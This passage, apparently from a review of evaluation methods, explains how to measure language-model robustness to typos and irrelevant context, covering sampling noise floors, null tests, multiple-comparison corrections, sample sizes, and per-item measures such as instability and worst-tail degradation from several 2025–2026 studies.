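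Atil and colleagues could only suggest a cause, because most of their models ran on other companies' servers. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) studied it on single processors they controlled. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when added from left to right, but 1,010 when the two fours are added first. To save time, a server processes several users' prompts in one batch, and the other prompts in the batch can change the order of the operations.

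Fu and colleagues ran each question 50 times alongside other prompts and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% by as much as 5%. Most were close to zero. The variation was concentrated in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, grew with batch size and was similar across models and processors.

The softmax function explains this pattern. With two possible tokens, a small change in the difference between their scores changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. A change of 0.1 shifts a probability of 50% by 2.5 points, but a probability of 99% by 0.1 points. At temperature zero, a small change in the scores alters the model's choice only if the two leading tokens are nearly tied. A longer reply gives more chances of a near-tie, and once one token differs, the rest of the reply can differ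 too.

A perturbation could make predictions noisier without lowering accuracy, by making the model less certain or its replies longer. Repeating only the clean queries would then underestimate the noise in predictions on perturbed inputs.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each question in a revised version of MMLU ten times. At a temperature of 0.3, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 64.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points between runs, because over a large test the answers that changed from right to wrong were largely offset by those that changed from wrong to right. The model gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on only 79% of the questions at that temperature, and on 50% at a temperature of 1.0.

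For Llama 3.3 70B, the share was 98% at temperature 0.3 and 94% at 1.0. For Mixtral 8x7B, it was 99% at 0.3, far higher than the agreement in the table above, even though the temperature there was zero. Pinhanez and colleagues had the model begin with the letter of its answer and in most experiments cut replies off after three tokens, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The questions and servers also differed. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023 in which unchanged models gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated queries.

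Averaging several answers per item reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, averaging K answers per item multiplies the variance of a model's accuracy by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction never exceeds two-thirds. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons of language models. For HumanEval, which has 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference between two models is about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

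Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a typo lowers a model's chance of labelling a review correctly from 51% to 49%, averaging many answers at a temperature of 1 will show a drop of 2 points on that review. At temperature zero, the same small change can reverse the model's answer, so that measured accuracy on the review falls from 100% to 0%. Evaluators should test the model at the temperature it will use in deployment.

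### The noise floor

Some robustness measures are above zero even when a perturbation has no effect. A measure's noise floor is its value when only sampling varies.

Take an item that the model answers correctly half the time, with or without a typo. If the evaluator collects one answer to each version, there are four equally likely results: right both times, wrong both times, a loss and a gain. The average signed change is zero, because losses and gains cancel. The average absolute change is 50 points, because half of the results are flips and each flip counts as 1. If the chance of a right answer is p instead of one half, the floor for the absolute change is

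p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

If a test of 1,000 reviews had 100 of this kind and 900 with fixed answers, a perturbation with no effect would still produce an average absolute change of 5 points.

Collecting more perturbed answers doesn't lower this floor if there is still only one clean answer. When the clean answer is right, which has probability p, the share of wrong answers among the perturbed versions averages 1 − p. When it is wrong, the share of right answers averages p. Weighting each case by its probability gives p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, which is again 2p(1 − p). The floor falls only when the evaluator collects more clean answers as well as more perturbed ones, as the table shows for an item with p = 50%.

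| Perturbed answers | Floor with one clean answer | Floor with equally many clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 50 points |
| 5 | 50 points | 25 points |
| 10 | 50 points | 18 points |
| 50 | 50 points | 8 points |

When a perturbation has no effect, the expected signed drop is zero. Flip rates, attack success rates and the drop to robust accuracy still have expected values above zero in that case, and for the drop to robust accuracy this value rises with the number of versions of each input.

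An average of absolute values stays above zero as long as some answers flip for any reason, so a significance test against zero is uninformative. Ackerman and colleagues averaged the absolute value of Cohen's h, divided by π, over the items of three datasets. The 95% interval excluded zero in 20 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and they describe the changes as small but systematic. On the dataset that asks whether a statement is abusive towards a social group, Granite-Chat 13B had a signed average of −0.04 and an absolute average of 0.18. The test needed a comparison with repeated runs of the unchanged items, which they do not report. They used temperature zero, so repeated runs may have differed little, but Atil and colleagues' results show that this isn't safe to assume.

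### A protocol

An evaluator can estimate the drop and the noise floor from the same test as follows.

1. Before collecting any answers, choose the measure, the perturbation types, the number of items and the number K of answers per item.
2. Query each unchanged item 2K times, and split the answers at random into a baseline and a control of K answers each.
3. Collect K answers to perturbed text for each item and perturbation type, either from K versions or from one version queried K times. Use the same settings and scorer throughout.
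4. Mix clean and perturbed queries in random order. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and an update between the two halves of a test would look like an effect of the perturbation.
5. For each item, compare the perturbed answers with the baseline, then the control with the baseline. Kaplan calls such a comparison of an unchanged model with itself a null test. Its average signed difference should be close to zero, and its average absolute difference estimates the noise floor.
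6. Calculate intervals by resampling whole items with all their answers. For an absolute measure, calculate the interval for its value minus the floor.
7. Report both accuracies, the numbers of losses and gains, K and the interval. If there is no significant drop, give the largest drop that the interval still allows.

The subtraction in step 6 gives zero on average if the perturbation does nothing, but it doesn't measure the exact size of an effect. If the chance of a right answer falls from 50% to 40% and K is 1, the flip rate is 50% with or without the perturbation, so the difference is zero even though accuracy fell by 10 points. The signed drop would show this loss.

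Testing many perturbation types increases the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent types that have no effect, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of types. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and treats the k smallest as significant.

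Suppose four perturbation types have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. One drop is significant under Bonferroni's correction, two under Holm's and three under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm's method remains valid when all the drops are measured against the same clean answers, so that an unusually good clean run would inflate them all at once. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies either Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg to every comparison between models in a test, so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

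### Items needed to detect a two-point drop

Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a drop of a given size δ at the 5% significance level. If f is the share of items that flip, the number of items needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − δ²)/δ².

The table shows the result for a drop of 2 points, with one answer to each version of an item. The last column includes the Bonferroni correction for ten perturbation types.

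| Share of items that flip | One perturbation type | Ten types |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 780 | 1,320 |
| 12% | 2,350 | 3,980 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 6,640 |

If 12% of answers flip, as in the worked example, the 872 SST-2 sentences that Zhu and colleagues used are enough to detect a drop of about 3.3 points but too few to detect a drop of 2 points. A pilot run can be used to estimate f.

Collecting more answers per item reduces the number of items needed but increases the total number of queries. Suppose 12% of answers flip after the perturbation and 8% flip between two clean runs, so most of the flips are prediction noise. With ten answers on each side, about 930 items are enough, compared with 2,350 with one answer, but the number of queries rises from 4,700 to 18,700, not counting the control. Adding items is therefore more efficient unless labelled reviews are scarce. Better scoring may also help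 less than more items, since most of the noise in Kaplan's tests came from the model's own variability rather than the judge.

Several standard sample-size calculators use Cohen's h and assume two separate samples. A user may try to adjust the result for pairing by multiplying it by one minus the correlation, but Kotawala showed that this gives only about half the number of items needed when the two accuracies are close. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, three of the five formulas and programs Kotawala checked gave 515 items after this adjustment, but the correct number is 1,028.

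## Flips in both directions that cancel in the average

If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly before someone adds typos and 900 correctly afterward, its accuracy drop is zero, but the two sets of 900 may not be the same. If 70 answers went from right to wrong and another 70 from wrong to right, the typos changed the result for 140 of the 1,000 reviews.

*perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for altering test questions, reports an example. One of its edits replaces a word with another that people often confuse with it. The edit barely changed any model's average accuracy, but it changed about fifty of each model's answers.

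### Instability and the worst tail

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measure such changes item by item. Let sᵢ₀ be the chance that a model answers item i correctly when the text is unchanged, and sᵢⱼ the chance under perturbation j. With M perturbations, the per-item change is

Δᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + ... + sᵢM)/M − sᵢ₀,

which is negative if the perturbations do harm on average. Instability is the average size of this change over N items, ignoring its direction:

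instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of items with the largest losses. It equals the mean of the m lowest values of Δᵢ with the sign reversed, where m is N/10 rounded up.

With one fixed answer per version, as in the example, Δᵢ is −1 for 70 reviews, +1 for 70 and 0 for the rest. Instability is 14%, the share of answers that flipped. The worst 100 reviews are the 70 losses and 30 reviews that didn't change, so worst-tail degradation is 70%. If the chance of a right answer had instead fallen by 14 points on half the reviews and risen by 14 points on the other half, the accuracy drop would still be zero and instability still 14%, but worst-tail degradation would be 14%.

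Since the drop is losses minus gains and instability is losses plus gains, the two together give each part:

average loss = (instability + drop)/2

average gain = (instability − drop)/2.

Both averages are over all items, and in the example each is 7 points.

### Random letters before the question

Zhang and colleagues tested how models respond to long stretches of irrelevant text. They made ten contexts of about 10,000 tokens each from random strings such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and placed them before the question as a separate message. The question stays the same, so its correct answer does too, which is harder to guarantee when a perturbation uses synonyms or paraphrases.

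They used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA Verified and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions, and 190 from GPQA Diamond. Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without context and twice with each of the ten contexts, at a temperature of 1. The researchers turned reasoning off or, where they couldn't, set it to the lowest level. Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, graded each reply by comparing its final answer with the correct one.

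Both measures have a noise floor. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues resampled the answers given without context, treated some of them as if they had been given with a context, and calculated both measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average for each measure from its original value. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the correction lowered instability from 6.7 to 4.6 points and worst-tail degradation from 36.8 to 26.2 points.

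The table shows the corrected results on MMLU-Pro for six of the models. All figures except clean accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
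| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The average accuracy of gpt-4.1 did not change, to one decimal place, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. For gpt-5.4, the formulas above give an average loss of about 3.4 points and an average gain of about 1.3. Mistral-Large-3's chance of a right answer fell by nearly 50 percentage points on its worst tenth.

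In 27 of the 32 combinations of model and question set, average accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points. But the changes don't always cancel. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA. High instability therefore doesn't show whether a perturbation did more harm than good. On GPQA, Gemini's instability was higher than Mistral's (13.6 against 11.3 points), but its worst-tail degradation was much lower (21.5 against 53.2).

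Among the models tested without reasoning, gpt-5.5 was the most consistently stable, with a worst-tail degradation of at most 12.2 points on any question set. The tests date from July 2026 and don't cover later models.

On HLE, gpt-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 point, but with a clean accuracy of 3.8% it had little to lose.

### How reliable the worst-tail figures are

Some questions fall in the worst tenth only through bad luck, so using the same answers to choose that group and to measure its loss exaggerates the loss. Subtracting the noise floor is one way to correct for this. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to choose the questions and the other half to measure the loss. This split gave a loss of 29.0 points instead of 26.2 for gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, and a higher figure in 31 of the 32 combinations. The main results are therefore more likely to be slightly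 too low than too high.

These figures are not very precise, however, because the worst tenth of 500 questions is only 50 questions. The 95% interval around the 29.0 runs from 19.9 to 38.1. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, where the worst tenth is 19 questions, the interval runs from 40.0 to 74.8.

Both measures average over the ten contexts before comparing with clean accuracy, so they can also hide changes. If a model always gets a question right except after one context, the per-item change is only 10 points, although the question would count as wrong under robust accuracy. If some contexts raise accuracy on a question and others lower it, the effects can cancel within that question.

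Zhang and colleagues found measurable instability with contexts of only ten tokens of random strings. The worst-tail degradation of gpt-5.4 kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while that of gpt-5.5 levelled off after 100. Random web pages and earlier questions with their answers also caused instability, so the effect is not limited to nonsense text.

### Different models, different questions

Different models seem to be fragile on largely different questions, so an evaluator probably cannot find the fragile questions once and drop or rewrite them. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-item changes was 0.00. When Zhang and colleagues compared the 50 questions on which each of two models lost the most, the overlap corresponded to about eight shared questions, while chance would give about five.

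Noise in the estimates is unlikely to explain this result, although it can push a correlation towards zero. When each model's answers were split in half, the per-item changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average. With estimates that reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) seems to find the opposite for altered images. Of the 41 inputs on which GPT-5.5's answer flipped, 31 also flipped the answer of Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model. The odds of a flip in Claude Opus 4.8 were also about five times as high on inputs that flipped Qwen3-VL-8B's answer as on inputs that did not.

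The two results may be compatible, even apart from the difference between text and images. A flip rate ignores the direction of a change, but the correlation Zhang and colleagues calculated depends on it. If two models had low confidence on the same questions, and a perturbation pushed each model towards or away from the right answer at random, they would flip on many of the same questions but their signed changes would be uncorrelated.

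Results from Zhang and colleagues give some support for this within a single model, gpt-5.4. They compared the model's uncertainty on each question without context, measured by s(1 − s), with how much its accuracy changed. Uncertainty's correlation with the squared change was 0.66 when they calculated both from the same answers, but only 0.21 when they used separate answers, so most of the first figure came from shared noise. Uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with the direction of the change. Repeating the clean query can therefore help identify questions whose answers may change, but not which of them will get worse.

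### Answering first and reasoning first

The prompt in the main experiment called for an answer with a brief explanation, and models often gave the answer first. In one example, gpt-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without context, it chose 19, worked out 20 in its explanation and then corrected its choice. After the random strings, it again chose 19, but miscalculated 11 + 9 as 19 in its explanation. The grader uses the final choice, so it would count the first reply as correct. A scorer that used the first option in the reply would mark both replies as wrong and record no change.

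Answers also flipped from wrong to right. One question asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer could sell a saw without a short-term loss, given direct costs of $13 and overheads of $10. Without context, gpt-5.4 added the two and answered $23. With the random strings, it correctly answered $13.

Reasoning before answering removed much of the instability. When gpt-5.4 used low reasoning effort, about 130 tokens per question, both measures fell sharply on MMLU-Pro and came close to those of gpt-5.5. Its accuracy without context rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. Raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for either model.

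Zhang and colleagues also told gpt-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode, to think step by step. On MMLU-Pro, instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. The improvement was smaller on the factual questions of SimpleQA, where worst-tail degradation fell from 11.8 to 7.6 points. This makes sense, since working step by step lets a model check a sum but not recover a missing fact.

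These results suggest that classifiers that write only a label may be the most exposed, because they are closest to the condition without reasoning. However, the tasks did not include text classification, and recognising a hostile review may be less sensitive to irrelevant text than arithmetic is.

### Brittlebench and the share of variance

*Brittlebench* measures per-item changes by splitting the variance of a model's results. It uses 15 kinds of perturbation on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, D the question and P the version of its text, with the original counted as one of the versions. Then

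Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first term measures how much the share of versions answered correctly differs between questions, which reflects their difficulty. The second measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

In the example with 1,000 reviews, the classifier is right on only one of the two versions of each of the 140 flipped reviews, so each has a variance of 0.25. The other reviews have a variance of zero, so the second term is 0.14 × 0.25, or 0.035. Total variance at 90% accuracy is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The brittleness score is therefore 0.035 / 0.09, or 39%, although the accuracy drop is zero.

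The score depends strongly on accuracy. If the classifier were right half the time and the same number of answers flipped, total variance would be 0.25 and the score only 14%. A more accurate model can therefore get a higher brittleness score with no more flips. *Brittlebench* reports that perturbations account for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures are hard to compare without knowing each model's accuracy.

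They are also upper bounds, as the paper acknowledges. A fuller version of the formula has a third term for variation between repeated runs of the same text, but *Brittlebench* ran each version only once, so any such variation counts as brittleness. A harsher set of perturbations would also raise every score.

Word-level changes, which include typos, extra spaces and deleted function words, lowered accuracy moderately, by an average of 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The largest drops from a single kind of change were 6.5 points for Claude (runs of extra spaces) and 9.3 points for GPT-5 (typos). Invalid perturbations probably explain little of the lost accuracy. In a check of 2,400 questions with the four riskiest kinds of change, a language model judged that only five had lost information needed for the answer, and its judgments matched those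 of human experts in 94% of cases.

Reasoning helped less here than with irrelevant context. On three of the more damaging word-level changes, telling Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced the average drop only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. This may be because typos damage the question itself, which the random strings leave intact. Reasoning may also have prevented flips that already cancelled each other, which would not change the average drop.

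### Rankings and written answers in Brittlebench

A single perturbation changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but a reordering requires only that two models with similar accuracy swap places. In one set of results, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B had average clean accuracies of 55.96% and 55.97%, so almost any change could have reversed their order. The rank correlations are more informative. When the prompt contained no worked examples, they ranged from 0.63 for line breaks added around the prompt to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation.

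*Brittlebench* originally scored the open-weight models by option probabilities and asked Claude and GPT-5 for a single letter. Both methods provide little evidence about answers in free text. A revised version lets the open-weight models reason in writing and extracts the option from an answer tag. Claude's and GPT-5's scores are the same in both versions, so they presumably still come from single-letter answers.

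For the open-weight models, word-level changes lowered average accuracy somewhat more with written answers than with option probabilities. The drop was 2.5 points instead of 2.0 for Qwen3-32B, and 5.8 instead of 4.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Hua and colleagues found written answers more stable than option probabilities, but they varied the instruction and left the questions unchanged. The comparison suggests that damage to the question can lower accuracy under either kind of scoring.

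Some of the accuracy losses with written answers still seem to come from missing labels. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on the original questions and 10.7% after the researchers put quotation marks around the prompt. Guessing would give roughly 20% to 25%, so many of the replies probably contained no readable answer tag.

A model can also fail a free-form task because it copies the perturbation into its answer. When *Brittlebench* altered individual words in programming problems, Qwen-32B's success rate fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. One reply contained the line "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which has the right logic but can't run because it repeats the split words of the prompt.

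### Signed effects, unsigned effects and noise

Ackerman and colleagues found a similar contrast with their scaled version of Cohen's h. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, books and countries, Llama3-70B's accuracy fell from 37% to 33% when they added typos or reworded the questions. The average signed effect was −0.04, while the average size of the effect was 0.15. By the same calculation as above, the average loss was about 0.10 and the average gain about 0.06, so gains cancelled more than half of the losses.

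The model had more room for gains on PopQA than on most tests, because it got 63% of the original questions wrong. On BoolQ, where it answered 89% of the original questions correctly, the signed effect was −0.03 and the unsigned effect only 0.07. The effects also varied by type of perturbation. On PopQA, typos and other surface changes had a larger signed effect than paraphrases (−0.05 against −0.03) but a smaller unsigned one (0.12 against 0.15). Paraphrases thus changed more answers but did less net harm, so the signed average alone would make surface changes look more disruptive.

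Part of the 0.15 may be noise. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) shows how much such noise can matter by comparing how often answers flipped when the worked examples in the prompt changed with how often they flipped when the prompt stayed the same.

| Model | Flips with different examples | Flips with an identical prompt | Difference |
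|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 11.4% | 9.1% | 2.3 points |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 6.8% | 1.5% | 5.3 points |

gpt-5.5 has a higher raw flip rate than claude-sonnet-4.6, but claude-sonnet-4.6 appears more sensitive to the examples once the control is taken into account. Likewise, some of the fifty changed answers per model in *perturber* might also have changed if the same query had been repeated.

### Choosing between the average and per-item measures

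The average drop is the right summary when only the number of errors matters. A company that sorts a million reviews to track customer opinion doesn't need to know that typos change which reviews it misreads, as long as it misreads no more of them. Measuring the average drop also takes far fewer queries. Getting one answer to both versions of 500 questions takes 1,000 queries, while the design used by Zhang and colleagues takes 20,000 for each model, plus as many calls to the grader.

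Even for such a company, the same number of errors can produce a different result. If the new errors label positive reviews as negative, the estimated share of positive reviews stays the same when the corrected errors were also positive reviews labeled negative, but falls when they were negative reviews labeled positive. Accuracy is unchanged in both cases. Reporting losses and gains separately for each label would reveal the difference.

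Instability matters more when people expect similar cases to get the same result. If a classifier decides which insurance claims need further checks, two customers whose claims differ only by a typo may get different decisions, and a better decision for a third customer doesn't make up for that. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports a stability measure alongside accuracy for similar reasons, and finds that stronger models handle surface changes that preserve meaning well.

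Worst-tail degradation is more useful when new errors do harm that gains can't offset. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a task in many steps, where one changed answer can trigger an irreversible action. The measure also helps when a developer plans to add a standard paragraph to every prompt. Some users' requests that used to work may then fail even if the average doesn't change, and the developer can look for these failures in the worst tenth of the items.
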